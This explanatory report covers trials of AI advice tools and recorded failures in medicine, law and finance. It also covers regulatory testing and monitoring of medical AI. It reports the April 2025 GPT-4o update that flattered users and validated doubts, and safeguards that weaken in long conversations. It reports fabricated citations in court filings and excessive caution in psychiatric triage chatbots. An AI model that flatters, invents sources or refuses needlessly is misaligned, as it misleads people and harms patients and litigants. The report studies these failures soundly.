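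Both versions used the same underlying model, so differences in preference tuning cannot explain the result. Better instructions can apparently fix some of the problem without retraining. However, every group used AI, so the study does not show that a chatbot is better than preparing without one. Only 1,656 of the 5,960 randomized participants started a conversation, and surveys immediately afterwards covered 460 conversations. Respondents may have been unusually satisfied.

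Patients' and doctors' ratings were not significantly correlated. The researchers tested only for at least a moderate correlation, so a weaker one may exist. Even so, a developer could not safely use patients' satisfaction in place of a medical review.

A larger trial did include patients who received no AI help. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for a specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists rated care coordination much higher with PreA (3.69 compared with 1.73), and patients found communication easier.

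PreA, which local stakeholders helped to design, also outperformed a version of the same model that was further fine-tuned on local dialogues. Training on realistic conversations does not guarantee better advice, perhaps because the model also learns the weaknesses of those conversations. The main measures were time and people's opinions of the consultation, which do not show that patients became healthier.

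### Clinicians with an AI second opinion

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. It reads the notes during an appointment and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem seems. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025, when the tool used GPT-4o.

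The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

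The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, and differences between clinics may explain why. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 and 1,088. Suppose AI reduces failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If the first clinic treats 70% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group, the overall failure rate is 2.3% with AI and 1.9% without it, even though AI helped at both clinics.

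The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers found no serious adverse events related to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

AI Consult did improve the clinical notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this gain may have come from better writing, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Antibiotic spending was also about $0.15 lower per patient, a saving larger than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

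Clinicians did not always use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly. The experts judged that only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert were justified.

An earlier Penda study had more encouraging results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. All the clinicians who used it and answered a survey said it improved care. However, patients' reports did not differ significantly: 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with AI Consult reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. OpenAI employees helped to write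 the study. The doctors who counted errors saw only the records, and when GPT-4.1 assessed the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% rather than 13%.

Individual patients can still benefit considerably. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinician who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and would normally have sent the child home. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch the problem, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

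*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, suggests why better notes may not lead to better care. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor examined the same patient and later assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The study did not randomly assign patients to different care, and only the doctor's plan affected treatment.

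Academic doctors who read only the notes rated the revised plans more favourably. Doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its feedback slightly, so missing information was only part of the problem.

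AI assistance had a much larger effect in a trial with 68 medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model and none without it chose the right diagnosis. Medical students may be better than the public at describing a case and judging a model's answer. The students diagnosed test cases, so the trial could not measure whether patients would benefit.

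### Law students checking court files

Trials of AI in legal work have also produced positive results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can give a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check that the creditor has met the legal requirements. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused.

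Sixty-six law students checked cases with or without the tool. Those using it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The benefit was greatest when a requirement involved a long search through documents, where errors fell by up to 62%. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case, less time than the students had, so the tool might help them even more, but time pressure could also make them less likely to check its recommendations.

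The tool probably succeeded in part because it checked a short list of fixed requirements and highlighted the passages behind each recommendation, so students could verify the recommendations. A person who asks a general chatbot about a debt may not have the documents or the training to check its answer.

Earlier trials had more mixed results. Worledge and colleagues cite one in which 59 law students drafted much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in the quality of their work. In another, AI highlighting cut the time 206 law students took to review legal complaints by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These trials tested people with legal training, so they do not show whether tenants or debtors make better decisions with a chatbot's advice.

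### Financial choices and financial outcomes

The financial experiments measured people's choices but not what happened to their money. Takayanagi and colleagues, for example, had participants rank stocks for an invented investor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) came closer to a real investment by encouraging participants to put a bonus payment into the strategy they had chosen. But the funds were fictional, and the researchers told participants afterwards that no money had been invested.

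One experiment with a recent model did involve real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed their decisions. The experiment measured the advice's influence rather than its quality, because no split was objectively correct.

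*AI Financial Advice* (2026) notes that many recent studies test models with clients or scenarios invented by researchers. The paper considers the questions people ask and how the effects of advice accumulate over a lifetime. This is closer to what clients need to know, but the study is not a trial that tracks clients' savings.

Such a trial would need many people, because investment returns depend heavily on luck. A common approximation for the number needed in each group is

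*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

If annual returns vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a trial would need about 3,600 people in each group to detect an average improvement of one point. A trial of debt advice could be smaller because interest and late fees depend less on the market, and researchers could tell from them within months whether the advice had helped.

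## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Trials have covered only a few kinds of advice. Much of the other evidence about ordinary use comes from medical case reports, court decisions, complaints and companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Such records can show that a failure affected real people, and a detailed one may explain why it happened. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the conversations that went well, and they rarely compare a model before and after preference tuning. OpenAI's accounts of a faulty ChatGPT update come closest to this comparison, because the company changed a model's training, released the result and then withdrew it.

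### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

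In the reinforcement learning stage of ChatGPT updates, OpenAI uses a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

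An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an answer that agrees with a false belief 0.5 points below one that corrects it. Two new signals each score the agreeing answer 1.5 points higher, and each gets 15% of the total weight. The combined score gap is then:

- primary signal alone: −0.50
- with one new signal: 0.85 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × 1.5 = −0.20
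- with both: 0.70 × (−0.5) + 0.30 × 1.5 = +0.10

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and λ = 4, tuning changes the rate to 5%, 16% and 39% respectively. A developer who tried each new signal separately would find that tuning still reduced agreement.

The update did well on the measures OpenAI trusted most. It generally looked good in offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But those reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded, so the update was likely to do well in the A/B test whether or not its advice was sound.

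OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health but focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

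OpenAI has confirmed this sequence of events, but the cause is less certain. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that the model became overly supportive because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more cautious second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

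Some retellings leave out this uncertainty. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

The contrast with the previous version is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, and each such update involves new post-training. But OpenAI reversed all of the update's changes together, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI could test its explanation by training the same update without that signal, but it mentions no such test in either account and gives no rates of sycophancy before and after the update. The theory of how optimization amplifies agreement fits what happened, but too little has been published to apply its formulas.

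The failure also involved a change in what people asked. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery does little damage when someone asks about a poem, but it could encourage someone who asks for medical advice to stop taking a medicine.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this update, and acting on testers' doubts could also catch faults that no existing test covers. Its plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction is less reassuring for professional advice, because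 a client may be happy with a poor pension plan for decades.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The model might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. This kind of distribution shift can occur even when the user and the subject stay the same. Tests that stop after one answer, as many of the medical tests do, cannot detect it.

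A long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 5% after ten replies and 63% after 200. To detect weakening, a test has to compare the risk per reply early and late in a conversation. OpenAI's August statement contains no such figures and no explanation for the weakening. One possible cause is that the tuning data contained mostly short conversations.

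A lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show how many replies were harmful, since attempts to dissuade him could also mention suicide.

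OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. It had chosen the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the result does not measure the error rate in ordinary use. Even a low error rate would matter, because OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring.

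OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after changes to training, performance in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These later results are harder to interpret because the company did not publish the starting rates. If the first figure means that the share of safe answers rose by half, that share can't have been above 67% before the change, or it would have passed 100%. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 95%, since the two tests may have used different conversations, but it suggests that the new test was considerably harder.

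OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT could recognize a risk that emerged across separate conversations. Another model wrote short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier messages for ChatGPT to use later. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, performance improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again gave no starting rates. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes.

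All these measurements come from the company that sells the product, and they cover self-harm and violence. They don't measure whether answers about drug doses or debts get worse after 100 messages.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an American emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many sedatives contained bromide.

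A man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay in hospital.

A patient told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not check his question, the answer or any warning in it. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They also thought the answer had probably concerned another use of the chemicals, such as cleaning.

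The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. The response noted that context mattered but included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more plausible. However, as the doctors describe it, their question did not mention food, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT would have recommended bromide as a seasoning. Asking the question with and without the word "diet" would help distinguish a dangerous error about nutrition from a failure to clarify what the user intended.

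Some coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) called a newspaper headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" sensational, but its own summary also describes the man as following AI advice. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which the service is not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Those terms may affect OpenAI's legal responsibility, but they don't show what the chatbot told the man.

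The case gives little evidence about preference tuning, since the model could have learned from chemistry texts that bromide can take chloride's place.

### Fabricated material in court

Courts keep much better records, because lawyers and litigants file their arguments in writing and opponents can look up the cases they cite. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, started a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough. The database covers invented cases, false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases.

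Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations in legal filings held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The total more than tripled in 11 months, but the number of new cases per quarter appears to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

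Those quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the total rose by 1,622. If the quarters refer to the dates of the cases, over 200 of the additions were older cases that he found later. Recent counts may rise too as he finds more cases, so part of the decline could be due to the delay in finding them. The fourth quarter was also only a little over half finished.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, particularly if lawyers and litigants are using AI more than before. Lawyers checking their citations more carefully could have the same effect. Judges may also have become less likely to comment on a false citation.

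Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings were written with AI, which the database doesn't record, and how many false citations nobody noticed. Coverage also differs between countries and is strongest in the United States because court documents are easier to get there.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed incidents. Lee, a barrister, had known of only two or three cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by now. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, and that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

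In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found fictitious citations in three of a California lawyer's filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. False citations can also mislead the people who decide cases. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist, according to Charlotin.

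Most of the recent entries in a May 2026 copy of the database list the AI tool only as "implied", so readers cannot trace them to a particular model. A few entries name legal research products, including LexisNexis and CoCounsel, in cases where judges fined lawyers over fabricated citations, but the lawyers could also have used another chatbot.

These records can't show why a model invented a case. It might have had no legal database to search, or just continued the text with something that looked like a citation. Preference tuning could contribute if raters who couldn't check citations preferred a confident list of cases to an admission that the model had found none.

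### Complaints about financial advice

Financial complaints in the UK are a poor source of evidence about chatbots. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, but consumers cannot bring it complaints about AI-generated financial advice, which is unregulated, a spokeswoman explained in LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected if something goes wrong'*. Specialist tools that firms create to give financial advice are more likely to be regulated, but general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not. An absence of ombudsman decisions about these chatbots' advice would therefore not indicate how often it causes losses.

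Many users don't know this. The same article describes a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, of people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. It found that 44% believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and nearly a third mistakenly expected compensation if the advice went wrong. In answers to a separate question, 38% endorsed making an investment decision based solely on information from AI.

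The financial ombudsman expected 228,600 new complaints in its current financial year, 15% more than it had budgeted for. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the service partly attributed the increase to consumers using AI to write their complaints. Most of those complaints could concern ordinary banking or insurance problems, so the overall caseload is not good evidence of bad AI advice.

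Asking users directly may produce better evidence. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, describes a review that the FCA published in July 2026. The review recommended that the regulator examine, within three to six months, how far consumers rely on general chatbots for decisions about savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm may follow. A useful study would record the chatbot's answer as well as the user's loss, because luck also affects returns.

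## How medicine checks AI systems before and after release

Incident records reveal failures only after they have affected people, so developers, regulators and hospitals also test medical software before release and monitor it afterwards. These checks can detect narrow-condition overfitting if they use data from the conditions in which people will use the product. But the law requires the strictest checks only for medical devices, and much of the health advice from chatbots comes from products that may not count as devices.

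### When advice software is a medical device

In the United States, the answer depends largely on who receives the advice. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration. Software for doctors, nurses and other professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions:

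- It does not analyse medical images, or patterns and signals from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the last condition, because people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they have no time to check them. An algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major stroke centre is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to enforce them on software that recommends one for acute back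 pain after an injury.

To meet the last condition, developers should describe their data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but did not disclose how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups or levels of breast density, or whether the validation data were independent. The FDA would treat this software as a device, partly because clinicians could not tell whether its results would generalize. Clinicians can use such disclosure to spot a change in conditions, but it does not test how the change affects the software. A developer who builds on another company's language model may struggle to provide these details, since AI companies rarely publish their tuning data.

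Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease does not meet the definition of a medical device, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 policy on low-risk wellness products with *General Wellness* (2026). The new policy explicitly covers non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure or glucose, if people use the results only for wellness and the product does not substitute for an authorized device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that a day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, though its decision-support guidance still refers developers to an international version of that document.

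These rules are hard to apply to general chatbots. A chatbot asked about chest pain may give the kind of recommendation that would make a dedicated product a medical device. But the definition depends on the maker's intended use, and OpenAI's terms, for example, exclude diagnosis and treatment. A company may therefore avoid medical review by presenting its chatbot as a general assistant, or its health service as a way to understand records and habits. A disclaimer might not be enough to avoid review if the product's functions and marketing suggest a medical purpose.

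British law also depends on a product's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can regulate AI only if it has a medical purpose. Makers can certify the lowest-risk devices (Class I) themselves, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) notes that this process does not verify their statements of intended purpose. European Union law uses a similar test but generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act will add duties for such products.

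In the AI Airlock programme, developers and the MHRA test how the rules work on real products. Its pilot had 40 applicants, four of which completed it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. One was Nu, a chatbot from the digital health company Numan that coaches people on food, exercise and habits during a weight-loss programme.

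Workshop participants accepted Nu's general advice as wellness support, but their view shifted when they considered a version that explained a user's blood tests, remembered health information and tailored its advice to a condition. Each feature seemed low-risk by itself, but together they made the product look like a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when discussing intended purpose in the abstract, but judged concrete scenarios mainly by what the product did. A company that reviews each new feature separately could therefore turn a wellness chatbot into a medical adviser without noticing.

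### Testing at another site and in different groups

In external validation, a developer tests a finished model on cases from a hospital whose data was not used to train it. This can reveal whether the model depends on one site's equipment or habits. In the MHRA's work on software that reads tissue slides, for example, differences in staining, scanners and image resolution could affect what a model detected. Advice software could similarly depend on one hospital's abbreviations or referral rules.

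Testing a model at a second hospital doesn't necessarily test it under different conditions. If both hospitals supply complete case notes, a model that handles patients' own messages poorly could pass at both. Local validation, in which the hospital that plans to use a product tests it on its own cases, has the same weakness if the hospital uses old records instead of the material the product will receive. Local validation can still find problems that a shared test misses, and the MHRA warns that even a national benchmark may not substitute for it.

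Evaluators use subgroup analysis to look for failures that an average hides. Suppose a model gives correct advice to 874 of 950 patients who write in their first language and 40 of 50 who don't. Its accuracy is 91.4% overall but 80% in the smaller group. With only 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval for that group runs from 67% to 89%, so the true gap between the groups could be small or very large. A hospital that wants a firm answer has to record whether patients are writing in their first language and recruit more who aren't.

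Some skin tones are uncommon in British dermatology data. The developers of DeepX AI, a skin-cancer triage tool in the Airlock, asked whether they could use foreign or synthetic data to correct poor performance for one group, and how to check that the correction did not worsen performance for another. The workshop discussed these questions but did not test a correction.

### A triage assistant moved from case notes to messages

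Suppose a developer has validated a triage assistant on complete case notes written by clinicians, and a health service wants to use it on messages that patients type into an app. The main metric is sensitivity, the percentage of true emergencies that the assistant sends to emergency care. In this invented example, the assistant caught 380 of 400 emergencies in the case notes, or 95% (95% confidence interval 92% to 97%). A test on notes from a second hospital gave the same result.

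The health service decides in advance that sensitivity must be at least 90%. It will approve the assistant if the whole confidence interval is above 90%, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise collect more data. It then gathers 5,000 consecutive messages, of which 200 turn out to concern emergencies. The assistant catches 164 of them:

sensitivity = 164 / 200 = 82% (95% confidence interval 76% to 87%)

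The assistant fails. The generalization gap is 13 points, with an interval of about 7 to 19. If the assistant had caught 190 of the 200 emergencies, the interval for the share caught would have been 91% to 97%, and it would have passed.

A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. If the sample had contained 30 emergencies and the assistant had caught 25, the confidence interval would have run from 66% to 93%, a range that includes both dangerous and acceptable performance. Overall accuracy would barely have shown the loss, even with all 5,000 messages. If the assistant handles 90% of non-emergencies correctly in both settings and 4% of cases are emergencies, its overall accuracy falls only from 90.2% to 89.7%.

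An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would score 100% on sensitivity, so the health service also needs a second measure. To avoid the excessive caution of the psychiatric triage chatbots, it could reject any assistant that sends more than 15% of non-emergency patients to emergency care.

Clinicians have to decide which messages concerned real emergencies. Two of them could judge each case from the message, a follow-up call and any treatment in the next week, without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third could settle disagreements. They must also review the messages that the assistant did not flag, since those contain the missed emergencies. This makes the test expensive, but they cannot measure the assistant's sensitivity from flagged cases alone.

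The replies are also difficult to score because an open-ended question has many acceptable answers. One solution is to score the action that a reply recommends, using rules written in advance. For example, the rules might count "go to hospital if the pain spreads to your arm" as a miss if the patient had already said that the pain had spread there. A language model can help sort the replies, but the MHRA concluded that evaluation by a language model does not provide sufficient assurance on its own.

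Sometimes the clinicians' answers used to judge an AI system are wrong. Octopath, a product that looks for cancer on tissue slides, reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. A test that treated the pathologists as always right would have counted many of those detections as errors. When the reference is imperfect, developers may do better to describe the result as agreement with the reference than as accuracy.

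The health service could investigate why the triage assistant failed by giving it complete notes on the same 200 patients. If it then caught 190 emergencies, a lack of medical knowledge would not explain most of the misses. The patients' messages might have left out important symptoms, or the assistant might have struggled with their wording. Adding the missing facts to the messages in the patients' own words would help show which explanation was right. Neither test would isolate the effect of preference tuning.

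### Silent running on real cases

In silent running, or shadow mode, a system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This lets researchers test it under realistic conditions without exposing patients to its mistakes. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes a detailed example by TORTUS AI. The company's product, a self-certified Class I device, listens to consultations and uses a language model to write clinical notes.

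The company tested two safety features on simulated consultations and, in shadow mode, on real ones. The Shell looks for invented content in a note and removes it. The Context Guardrail screens the extra text that clinicians can type in, to block instructions that would push the model beyond note-taking. The table gives the percentage of notes with at least one statement that the consultation did not support and that could affect a clinical decision.

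| Features switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail reduced the problem significantly in simulated consultations but not in real ones. The published figure of 30% suggests some benefit, but it may be a misprint, because the standard deviation beside it fits a rate of about 40%. The Guardrail's results probably differed between settings because the researchers had added a test prompt to every simulated consultation, and many of these prompts were designed to change the model's behaviour. Clinicians added text in only about 15% of the real consultations and rarely tried to manipulate the model.

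This is good evidence that silent running can correct a misleading test result. Anyone relying on the simulation would have overestimated how much the Context Guardrail improved everyday notes, although the feature may still protect against rare misuse. The simulated cases were also heavily skewed towards infections, whereas cardiovascular conditions were the largest category when the company classified 53,681 real consultations from one week.

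The percentages are less certain. GPT-5.2, not a clinician, judged whether each unsupported statement could affect care. In one flagged note, the model had recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which could steer a later doctor away from a work-related lung disease. The measure covered only unsupported additions, so it would not have detected a note that left out an important symptom. TORTUS AI also ran the tests on its own product.

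Results from a silent version of the triage assistant would be harder to interpret, because it could not ask patients anything. They would show how well the assistant handles a first message, but not whether it asks useful questions or what people do with its advice, which the Oxford trial measured. The health service could find out both by letting the assistant talk to patients while a nurse approves each reply before the patient sees it.

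### Monitoring after release

An AI system's performance can change after it passes a test because the patients, clinicians or software are different. Drift monitoring tracks a measure over time and triggers a review when it crosses a threshold. According to the MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025), FAMOS, a service by Newton's Tree in the Airlock's pilot, aims to identify such changes in other companies' medical AI in real time.

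A useful alarm threshold has to separate real change from chance. Octopath's sensitivity was about 91% but varied notably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patient population. That may be right, but if a laboratory saw 50 positive cases a week, chance alone would often move the weekly figure anywhere between about 83% and 99%. An alarm set at 88% would then often go off when the system's sensitivity hadn't changed. Combining several weeks of data would reduce the noise but delay detection of a real decline.

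With a very large sample, a fall from 95.0% to 94.8% could be statistically significant without making much difference to patients. The MHRA therefore recommends that developers justify thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds. This may be difficult for rare diseases. The makers of Eye2Gene, which helps identify genetic eye disease, had difficulty because there are few patients, outcomes may take a long time to appear, and genetic tests often give no clear answer.

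Monitoring the inputs is quicker, because nobody has to work out the correct advice first. A health service could track the length and language of messages, the symptoms they mention and the patients' ages. If it had validated the triage assistant on adults and a tenth of the messages now concerned toddlers, it would know that the earlier result no longer covered all its patients. The assistant might still handle the new cases well, but the service would need to test it again to find out.

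Many companies count human review as a safety measure, but its effectiveness can also change over time. In the TORTUS trial, about 98.9% of the content in notes was supported by the real consultations when both safety features were on, and workshop participants pointed out that clinicians may check a reliable product less carefully. If the share of notes with an error falls from 2% to 1% over a year, but reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to catching half, the share with an uncorrected error rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

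Review times and the number of edits can give early signs that clinicians are becoming less attentive, but these signs are ambiguous because a better model also needs fewer edits. Measuring how many known errors clinicians catch in a set of test notes would be more direct. Even attentive clinicians may respond badly to advice, as experts found when they examined clinicians' reactions to alerts in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

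### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. British rules now require the makers of medical devices to monitor them more actively after sale, and the MHRA collects reports of harm through its Yellow Card scheme. But the MHRA notes that the monitoring rules rely on changes in performance being distinct and detectable, while some AI systems change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe.

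People can report a failure only if they recognize it and connect it to the software. If the triage assistant wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient might later go to another hospital, where nobody knows about the message. If one in ten of the 36 missed emergencies led to a report, the health service would learn of roughly four.

A report can help explain a failure only if it includes the full conversation, the model's version and any hidden instructions. The doctors in the bromide poisoning case had none of these. With this information, investigators could test altered versions of the question to learn which condition caused the bad advice.

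### Approval after a model changes

An update can invalidate all earlier tests. Regulators traditionally ask whether a change is significant enough to need a new assessment. This is difficult to answer for AI because the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect. The MHRA gives the example of a workflow change that means clinicians no longer confirm the output. The model stays the same, but its mistakes can now reach patients directly.

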